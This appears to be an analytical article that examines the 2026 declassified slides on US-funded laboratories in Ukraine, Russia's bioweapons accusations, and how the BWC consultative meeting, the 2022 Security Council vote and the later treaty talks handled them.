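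ODNI (2026) offers four slides as its supporting evidence, all about Ukraine. The slides are numbered 10, 2, 3 and 5, so they probably come from longer presentations. Fox News' *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified data on US-funded foreign biolabs* described the release as records detailing the funding of more than 120 laboratories, but the slides do not contain that figure or a list of countries. They also do not mention gain-of-function research.

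The documents do record American funding. The first slide is an intelligence assessment of a veterinary institute in Kharkiv, one of more than 40 Ukrainian laboratories that received help from the Pentagon's programme. NTD's *US Funded More Than 40 Biolabs in Ukraine, Declassified Documents Show* quotes the assessment's main judgement, that the institute "probably houses at least some dangerous pathogens" and remains vulnerable to information operations, seizure or damage. As recently as 2019, the institute had safety and security deficiencies, most notably in rooms where staff handled *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes disease in livestock and people. This slide is the most useful page of the release and supports Gabbard's old worry about security. It also mentions that Russia had accused the United States of bioweapons work in the building's basement, and it lists Russian information operations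 among the threats to the institute.

The second slide, headed "Over 40 Labs Built and Supported", has a map and a list of pathogens that includes anthrax, plague, tularemia, Ebola, Marburg, Lassa, SARS and swine fever. Many of these are unsurprising in a country with Soviet-era pathogen collections and swine fever in its pigs. Ebola, Marburg and Lassa are harder to explain, because those viruses circulate in Africa. But the list gives no source, date or quantity, so a reader cannot tell whether it refers to live virus, a diagnostic test or a mistake. The map also puts Kyiv in the wrong place, which casts doubt on the slide's accuracy. In *Russia, China and Tucker Carlson lack evidence on Ukraine bioweapons labs*, Greenberg and Cercone (2022) report that only about a dozen of the laboratories research deadly pathogens and that the others are smaller diagnostic sites.

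The third slide gives costs under the heading "USG Investment", meaning money from the US government.

| Laboratory | Total cost | Permit for especially dangerous pathogens |
|---|---:|---|
| Kherson diagnostic laboratory | $1,728,822 | In progress |
| Institute of Veterinary Medicine | $2,109,375 | In progress |
| Central Reference Laboratory, at the anti-plague institute in Odesa | $3,492,551 | Issued September 2010 |
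| Zakarpattia diagnostic laboratory | $1,920,432 | Issued March 2012 |

The total is about $9.25 million, less than 5 percent of the $200 million the Pentagon had already said it spent in Ukraine. The money went on design, construction, laboratory equipment and furniture. The slide doesn't list a fermenter, but it doesn't itemise the equipment, so a fermenter can't be ruled out.

The last slide is titled "Web of Connections to U.S. BW Defense Industry" ("BW" means biological weapons or warfare). It links Ukrainian institutes to American agencies, universities and the World Health Organization, and states that the United States paid for research on the genome of highly pathogenic bird flu. Studying a genome usually means reading it, not changing what the virus can do, as gain-of-function research does. The release also includes a table of projects on animal diseases such as African swine fever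 and bird flu. Reason traced the table to a report that a federal contractor had published openly in 2019.

### Was there a cover-up?

Gabbard said the documents showed that officials had lied about the laboratories' existence. She has a point about some of her critics, because journalists rushing to deny that there were bioweapons laboratories sometimes denied that there were any laboratories. *Forbes* wrote on 13 March 2022 that there was no evidence of American support for biological laboratories in Ukraine, two days after the Pentagon had published how many sites there were and how much it had spent.

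The US government had already made some of this information public. The Kyiv Independent's *Tulsi Gabbard's last pass to Russia* cites a public American statement from April 2020 on the Pentagon's work with Ukrainian laboratories. Gabbard's third slide cites the embassy's website for two of the permits. According to The Deep Dive's *What Gabbard Called Never-Before-Seen Intelligence Was a Decades-Old Pentagon Program*, her office wrote on X on 14 June that it had compiled the data on slide 4 from open sources and checked them against US government records, including embassy data. This is hard to reconcile with her description of the release as "never before seen intelligence", although the Kharkiv assessment may well have been new to the public.

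The Pandora Report (2026), a newsletter from the biodefence programme that Gregory Koblentz directs at George Mason University, pointed out that the first slide was a draft memo with unresolved comments in the margins, that the map was "grossly inaccurate", and that none of the material came from a finished intelligence product. Al Mauroni, a former Pentagon biodefence official, called the release a "nothing burger".

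Laura Loomer, a conservative activist, made the more serious charge that several of the graphics closely resembled material Russia had already published, with ODNI's branding added. The Pandora Report also says that the last two slides come straight from a Russian briefing. DisinfoWatch, a Canadian site that tracks disinformation, says only that the fourth slide may reuse a graphic that Russia gave the Security Council in 2022. Some of the underlying material comes from Black & Veatch, the American contractor that built the laboratories. Copying it from a Russian briefing would embarrass an intelligence office, but it would not make the contractor's figures false.

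Gabbard also ordered the intelligence agencies to collect more information on foreign laboratories. Her press release mentions new details about clinical trials but does not give them. Her final release that month concerned COVID-19 and Anthony Fauci, the former head of the US infectious diseases institute. *Tulsi Gabbard’s Fauci Files Don’t Prove What She Says They Prove* (DiResta, 2026) criticises that release as another case of politicised intelligence.

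### Kyiv's denial and Moscow's response

Ukraine's foreign ministry rejected the allegations as baseless and said the cooperation had strengthened public health, disease surveillance and laboratory safety. In Moscow, Maria Zakharova said the release confirmed what she and the Defence Ministry had been saying all along. The Russian state broadcaster RT said some Ukrainian laboratories had done gain-of-function research. Gabbard's press release made that claim about some of the laboratories worldwide but did not say that any of them were in Ukraine. Antibot4Navalny, a group that follows Russian influence campaigns, told The Kyiv Independent that a bot network known as Matryoshka published at least six fake videos about the disclosure in a single day.

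The Defence Ministry gave its formal response on 19 June. Alexei Rtishchev, who now holds Kirillov's post, said that others had dismissed Russia's claims as disinformation but the American documents had changed the situation. Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reports that he cited the map and the pathogens beside it, including Marburg and Ebola, and that the ministry called the release further evidence that Ukraine had violated the BWC. Sputnik's *New Evidence Points to Military-Focused Biolab Research in Ukraine* (2026) reports that the ministry also said that day that documents its forces had captured in Ukraine showed research beyond the country's public health needs. This claim is more modest than those Kirillov made in 2022. The BWC permits peaceful research, even when it goes beyond a country's immediate health needs.

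## How the Security Council and the treaty's members judged Russia's case

Russia took its case to the UN Security Council on 11 March 2022, five days after its Defence Ministry began publishing the captured Ukrainian papers. Russia raised the matter there again on 18 March and 13 May (Quinn 2022, *Russia Calls Meeting of Biological Weapons Convention*). At the first meeting Izumi Nakamitsu, who heads the UN's disarmament office, said the UN was not aware of any biological weapons programmes. Her office said the same in May and October.

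France and Albania later cited this answer against Russia, but it is weaker than it sounds because the office has neither the mandate nor the technical means to investigate a suspected breach. On 18 March Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, argued that the office relied on Ukraine's own annual declarations and, correctly, that it could not check them. The answer shows that the UN knew of nothing that pointed to a weapons programme, but it might not have known about a well-hidden one.

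On 13 May Nebenzya went further and presented the laboratories as a threat that justified the invasion. According to UN News' *Ukraine* (2022), one delegate replied that the claims were "outlandish" and deserved the Council's attention only as a possible sign that Russian forces were planning a chemical or biological attack that they would blame on someone else. NATO and the G7 had given similar warnings in March.

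### Ten days to answer

BWC members are supposed to raise their doubts with each other. In 1996, Cuba asked Washington for an explanation within days of finding the crop pest, then spent six months pursuing the matter through letters and UN bodies before requesting a formal consultative meeting. Zanders finds no sign that Russia consulted either accused government before 13 June 2022, when it had already been to the Security Council three times.

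That day Russia sent the United States a diplomatic note and asked for a reply within ten days. The Americans replied on the tenth day that the attached documents were "unreadable or virtually unreadable". They asked for legible copies, promised an answer within 30 days of receiving them, and complained that the note contained no questions. Russia rejected the request for copies and on 29 June called for a formal consultative meeting, the second in the treaty's history.

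The meeting opened in Geneva on 26 August with a short procedural session and resumed from 5 to 9 September. Delegates met in private and kept no summary records, but states could publish their papers. More than 70 are available, so outsiders know far more about this meeting than about the one in 1997.

### Russia's questions

According to Lentzos, in *Biological weapon allegations*, Russia concentrated on four subjects: an American patent, the strain collections in Ukrainian laboratories, the Pentagon's funding, and a Turkish Bayraktar drone with equipment that could spray more than 20 litres of aerosol. A sprayer is part of a biological weapon only if someone means to fill it with a pathogen. The patent was for a drone that releases infected mosquitoes, an idea that Igor Giorgadze had already used in accusations against the Lugar Center in 2018. Russia argued that the mosquito container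 must already exist because American law requires a complete description of the actual machine, but an inventor can patent a device without building it.

Russia's best evidence was a report by inspectors from Ukraine's health ministry, who visited the Mechnikov anti-plague institute in Odesa in December 2018. The Russian Federation's *Questions to Ukraine regarding compliance with obligations* (2022) draws heavily on it. The national collection there held 654 strains: 422 of cholera, 189 of tularemia, 32 of anthrax and 11 of brucellosis. Eight cryogenic containers outside the national collection held another 596 items, including tick-borne encephalitis viruses. The inspectors found no records of the strains' condition and no justification for keeping so many tubes of the same strains at different passages (successive regrowths of a culture). The institute had done only three studies in its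 main field in 2018, and because only one of them used the live collection, Russia asked what the rest of the strains were for.

That was a fair question, since the BWC forbids keeping agents in quantities that have no peaceful justification. But the inspectors' findings suggest neglect. Some of the material came from Bioprom, a defunct company, and had been used to make diagnostic or immunological products. A commission should have decided in 2002 whether it was worth keeping, but never did the work. A weapons programme would also need a large amount of one or two strains, whereas Odesa had tubes of hundreds of different strains. Russia may have counted some storage units twice in its total of "more than two thousand", because 32 anthrax items appear in two of the lists it seems to have added together.

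Russia also asked why the Pentagon paid for work on anthrax, tularemia and swine fever when Ukraine had outbreaks of measles and rubella. The American programme exists to secure and detect dangerous pathogens, so its priorities are not surprising, and Ukraine can fight measles with other money. By Russia's own figures, African swine fever cost the country more than 47 billion roubles between 2008 and 2021, which gives its neighbours a good reason to monitor wild boar. The project on glanders, mainly a disease of horses, is harder to explain, because Russia says Ukraine has never had a case. Ukraine may have wanted to be able to recognise the disease if it arrived. A careless error in Russia's paper gives the same project number, TAP-6, to both glanders and swine fever.

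Russia's papers contradicted each other on whether the 2005 agreement obliged Ukraine to send the Pentagon all its strains. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Questions for the United States regarding compliance with obligations under Article IV* (2022) acknowledged that Ukraine had to send them only on request. It argued that the agreement would make a violation possible if the Pentagon chose strains for their virulence or resistance to antibiotics, but it cited no such request.

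The same paper quotes a 2015 memo from the Kherson branch of Ukraine's security service. Its officers disliked giving a foreign military programme access to Ukrainian laboratories and wanted the security services to monitor the contractor, Black & Veatch. If the memo is genuine, some Ukrainian officials were suspicious of the programme too. But the officers also feared that someone might use the programme's data to accuse Ukraine of developing biological weapons. They would be unlikely to describe the risk that way if they had found a real weapons programme.

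### How the delegations divided

The United States and Ukraine answered on 5 and 6 September with statements and technical presentations. They said the laboratories' work was peaceful, and the United States defended much of its aid as cooperation that the BWC encourages. Britain contributed its own technical analysis of Russia's evidence. Zanders writes that the United States and Ukraine addressed the concerns Russia had sent them. China said the Americans had not fully answered, and it submitted its own list of questions. On 5 September, two days before other countries gave their national statements, Russia's delegation was collecting signatures for a statement deploring the meeting's outcome.

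Eighty-nine of the treaty's members, fewer than half, took part, along with Syria, which has signed the treaty but not ratified it. Lentzos sorted their public positions into groups.

| Position | Number of states |
|---|---:|
| Accused the United States and Ukraine of a breach | 1 (Russia) |
| Supported Russia's use of the procedure or said it had left questions to answer | 8 |
| Rejected the allegations, besides the two accused | 42 |
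| Supported the treaty and its procedures without taking a side | 12 |
| Published no view | 25 |

News reports gave the result as 35 to 7, because the Czech Republic had spoken for 35 states (the EU's members and others that joined them) and seven had signed the closing statement with Russia. Lentzos accepts the numbers but thinks they are misleading, because none of the seven said that the United States or Ukraine had broken the treaty. Even Iran, which supported Russia's right to call the meeting, did not sign the statement. Zimbabwe signed it, although the final report does not list it as a participant. The states that stayed silent can't be counted as supporting Russia either. Two of them, Jordan and Iraq, had signed a joint statement with the United States a week earlier praising the threat reduction programme.

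The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) gives the result in one sentence: "No consensus was reached regarding the outcome". This was almost inevitable, since consensus required both Russia and the United States to agree. The arms control lawyer Jozef Goldblat had warned in 1972 that direct consultation was unnecessary between friendly nations and would not work between countries at war.

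The 1997 meeting, which 75 members attended, was also inconclusive. Quinn cites an article from the time by the research group VERTIC, which said nobody could establish a "direct causal link" between the American aircraft and the insects. Still, Cuba's charge was easier to test than Russia's. Zanders suggests that the United States could have asked for independent DNA analysis of the pests' origin. Because Cuba alleged an actual attack, it could also have sought an investigation under the UN Secretary-General's procedure for alleged use of such weapons. Russia accused Ukraine and the United States of developing and stockpiling weapons, which that procedure does not cover. Cuba and the United States dropped their dispute after 1997, but Russia kept pressing its accusations.

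### The Article VI complaint

On 24 October 2022 Russia became the first country to lodge a complaint with the Security Council under Article VI. It attached a 310-page dossier, which according to Lentzos contained the same information Russia had given the treaty's members in Geneva a few weeks earlier.

Russia also submitted a draft resolution, whose terms appear in UN Press' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance* (2022), to set up a commission of all 15 Council members. The commission was to report by 30 November, two days after the BWC's review conference opened. Its members would have included Russia and the United States, but not Ukraine. The draft did not specify who would chair the commission or how it would gather evidence. The only hint that anyone might visit a laboratory was Nebenzya's reference on 27 October to "dispatching" the commission.

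A visit would have been difficult anyway, because UN investigators would have needed Ukraine's permission even to enter territory that Russian troops held. Zanders adds that evidence from occupied laboratories would have had little forensic value, because Russia had controlled the sites for months and no neutral party could rule out tampering.

The Council voted on 2 November. China and Russia voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The draft needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even without the three votes against. The Council's president announced that it lacked the required number of votes, not that anyone had vetoed it. Zanders takes this as a sign that the vote was procedural, which would mean that no permanent member could veto the draft, but he reports that lawyers for at least one permanent member disagreed.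 The announcement alone doesn't settle this, because a draft with two votes in favour fails under either rule. The veto rule could decide whether a future complaint is investigated, if nine members want an investigation and a permanent member doesn't.

### What the abstentions meant

The ten abstaining members had agreed in advance to vote alike, according to Zanders, but their reasons differed. The verbatim record of the UN Security Council's *9180th meeting* (2022) gives Mexico's reasons. Its delegate was willing in principle for the Council to take up a complaint under Article VI despite the lack of a precedent, but said that Russia had not supplied the credible evidence needed to start an investigation. Mexico also thought that 28 days was unrealistic and that Russia, as a party to the war, could not be "judge and jury". For comparison, it cited the inspection commission that the Council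 created for Iraq in 1999, which had a detailed mandate.

Mexico was therefore judging whether Russia had done enough to justify a flawed inquiry. It did not rule on what the laboratories had done. Ghana said more directly that only further assessment by "relevant institutions" could settle the question of Ukraine's biological programmes.

Eight of the 15 members said that Russia's evidence was inadequate or that Russia had not met the conditions for an investigation: the three that voted against, and Albania, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and Norway. Norway came closest to judging the facts, saying after a detailed review of the dossier that the documents strongly suggested the cooperation had a legitimate peaceful purpose. India, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates gave mainly procedural reasons. Gabon, which had called for an investigation six days earlier, did not explain its vote. The record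 therefore does not fully support Lentzos's conclusion that 13 members thought the allegations lacked evidence.

### Were Russia's opponents afraid of an investigation?

Before the vote, Russia's delegate, Dmitry Polyanskiy, said Western countries were "simply fearful" of a commission that would examine Russia's materials. He argued that they had substituted their own national assessments for a decision by the Council.

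Britain replied that Russia had already had a full hearing in Geneva. France said the evidence, which it had examined in detail, did not merit further consideration. These replies don't fully answer Polyanskiy, because governments that trust their own assessment could still let a neutral team check it. None of the three Western permanent members proposed such a team at that meeting.

But Russia had not proposed one either. According to an unofficial account of the negotiations that Zanders cites, several members asked for a precise mandate, structure and working methods but did not reject an investigation outright. Russia did not take up their suggestion. If Russia wanted an inquiry that others would believe, this was its best chance, and if the West had refused a serious plan, Polyanskiy's charge would have been much stronger.

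### The treaty talks since 2022

The dispute continued at the BWC's ninth review conference, held from 28 November to 16 December 2022. Russia blocked any mention in the final document of how the Geneva meeting and the Council vote had ended, and other countries blocked Russia's proposed language on Articles V and VI. The conference ended without a final declaration, so the treaty received no formal review, but members agreed to create a working group on strengthening it, whose topics include verification.

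Russia revived its complaint in that group, raising the Ukrainian laboratories several times in August 2023. When the chair said the subject was not on the agenda, Russia submitted its questions as a working paper, which the group then had to consider. Russia also said that a member could call formal consultative meetings as often as it liked.

By August 2026 the BWC working group was negotiating its final report. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), daily reports by the independent observer Richard Guthrie, names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. Russia wanted members to consider its proposal to add overseas military laboratories to their annual declarations. This change would address Russia's old complaint about the American reports, and more disclosure could also help the countries it had accused.

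On the session's second day, the chair cited a calculation that delegates had provisionally agreed 90.6 percent of the text. The rest was harder to agree on, and the dispute over Ukraine was only part of the reason for the delay. The United States resisted language on funding from outside the treaty's membership, and countries disagreed about export controls on biological materials and technology. The session closed on 21 August with a short procedural report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The group then had five negotiating days left before it had to report to the 2027 review conference, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

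The last session began on 7 December 2026 and was due to end on 11 December, three days before the annual meeting of the treaty's members. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said by video on the opening day that the treaty still had no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026)).

### Gabbard's slide at the General Assembly

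In June 2026, Tulsi Gabbard's office released slides that gave Russia something new to cite. *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind*, an article from the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, contrasts the release with the failed vote of 2022 and notes that the slides cover more than 40 facilities in Ukraine. But the Pentagon had published the number of sites months before that vote.

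In October 2026 Konstantin Vorontsov, a Russian foreign ministry official who had led his country's delegation in Geneva, told the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, that work on components of biological weapons had taken place, or was still taking place, in Ukraine near Russian territory. He also said that Gabbard had confirmed Moscow's position (Sputnik's *俄外交部：在五角大楼的支持下 在乌克兰本地研发过生物武器组件* (2026)). Russia had reached its conclusion well before it saw the slides, since Vorontsov had told the same committee almost exactly the same thing on 22 October 2025 (TASS's *Ukraine may still be developing components for biological weapons — Russian MFA*).

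Vorontsov made a new claim about Odesa, that the Central Reference Laboratory at the Mechnikov institute was "directly designated" as a place of "bioweapons storage". RIA Novosti's *МИД* (2026) attributed the designation to US intelligence data that Gabbard had presented. *МИД РФ* (2026), in the Russian government's newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, had a headline saying that the United States had named the place in Odesa where biological weapons were stored.

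The phrase on the American slide is "Storage of BW Pathogens from Soviet Era". Vorontsov's version leaves out "pathogens", so the slide seems to describe weapons rather than microbes. It also leaves out "from Soviet Era", so an inherited collection sounds like a current arsenal. The original wording is ambiguous, since "BW pathogens" could mean strains left over from the Soviet weapons programme or species that someone could use in a weapon, but neither is a finished weapon. The phrase also suggests why the Odesa institute kept so many strains that it hardly used, which Russia had asked about in 2022. At least some of them were probably old Soviet stock.
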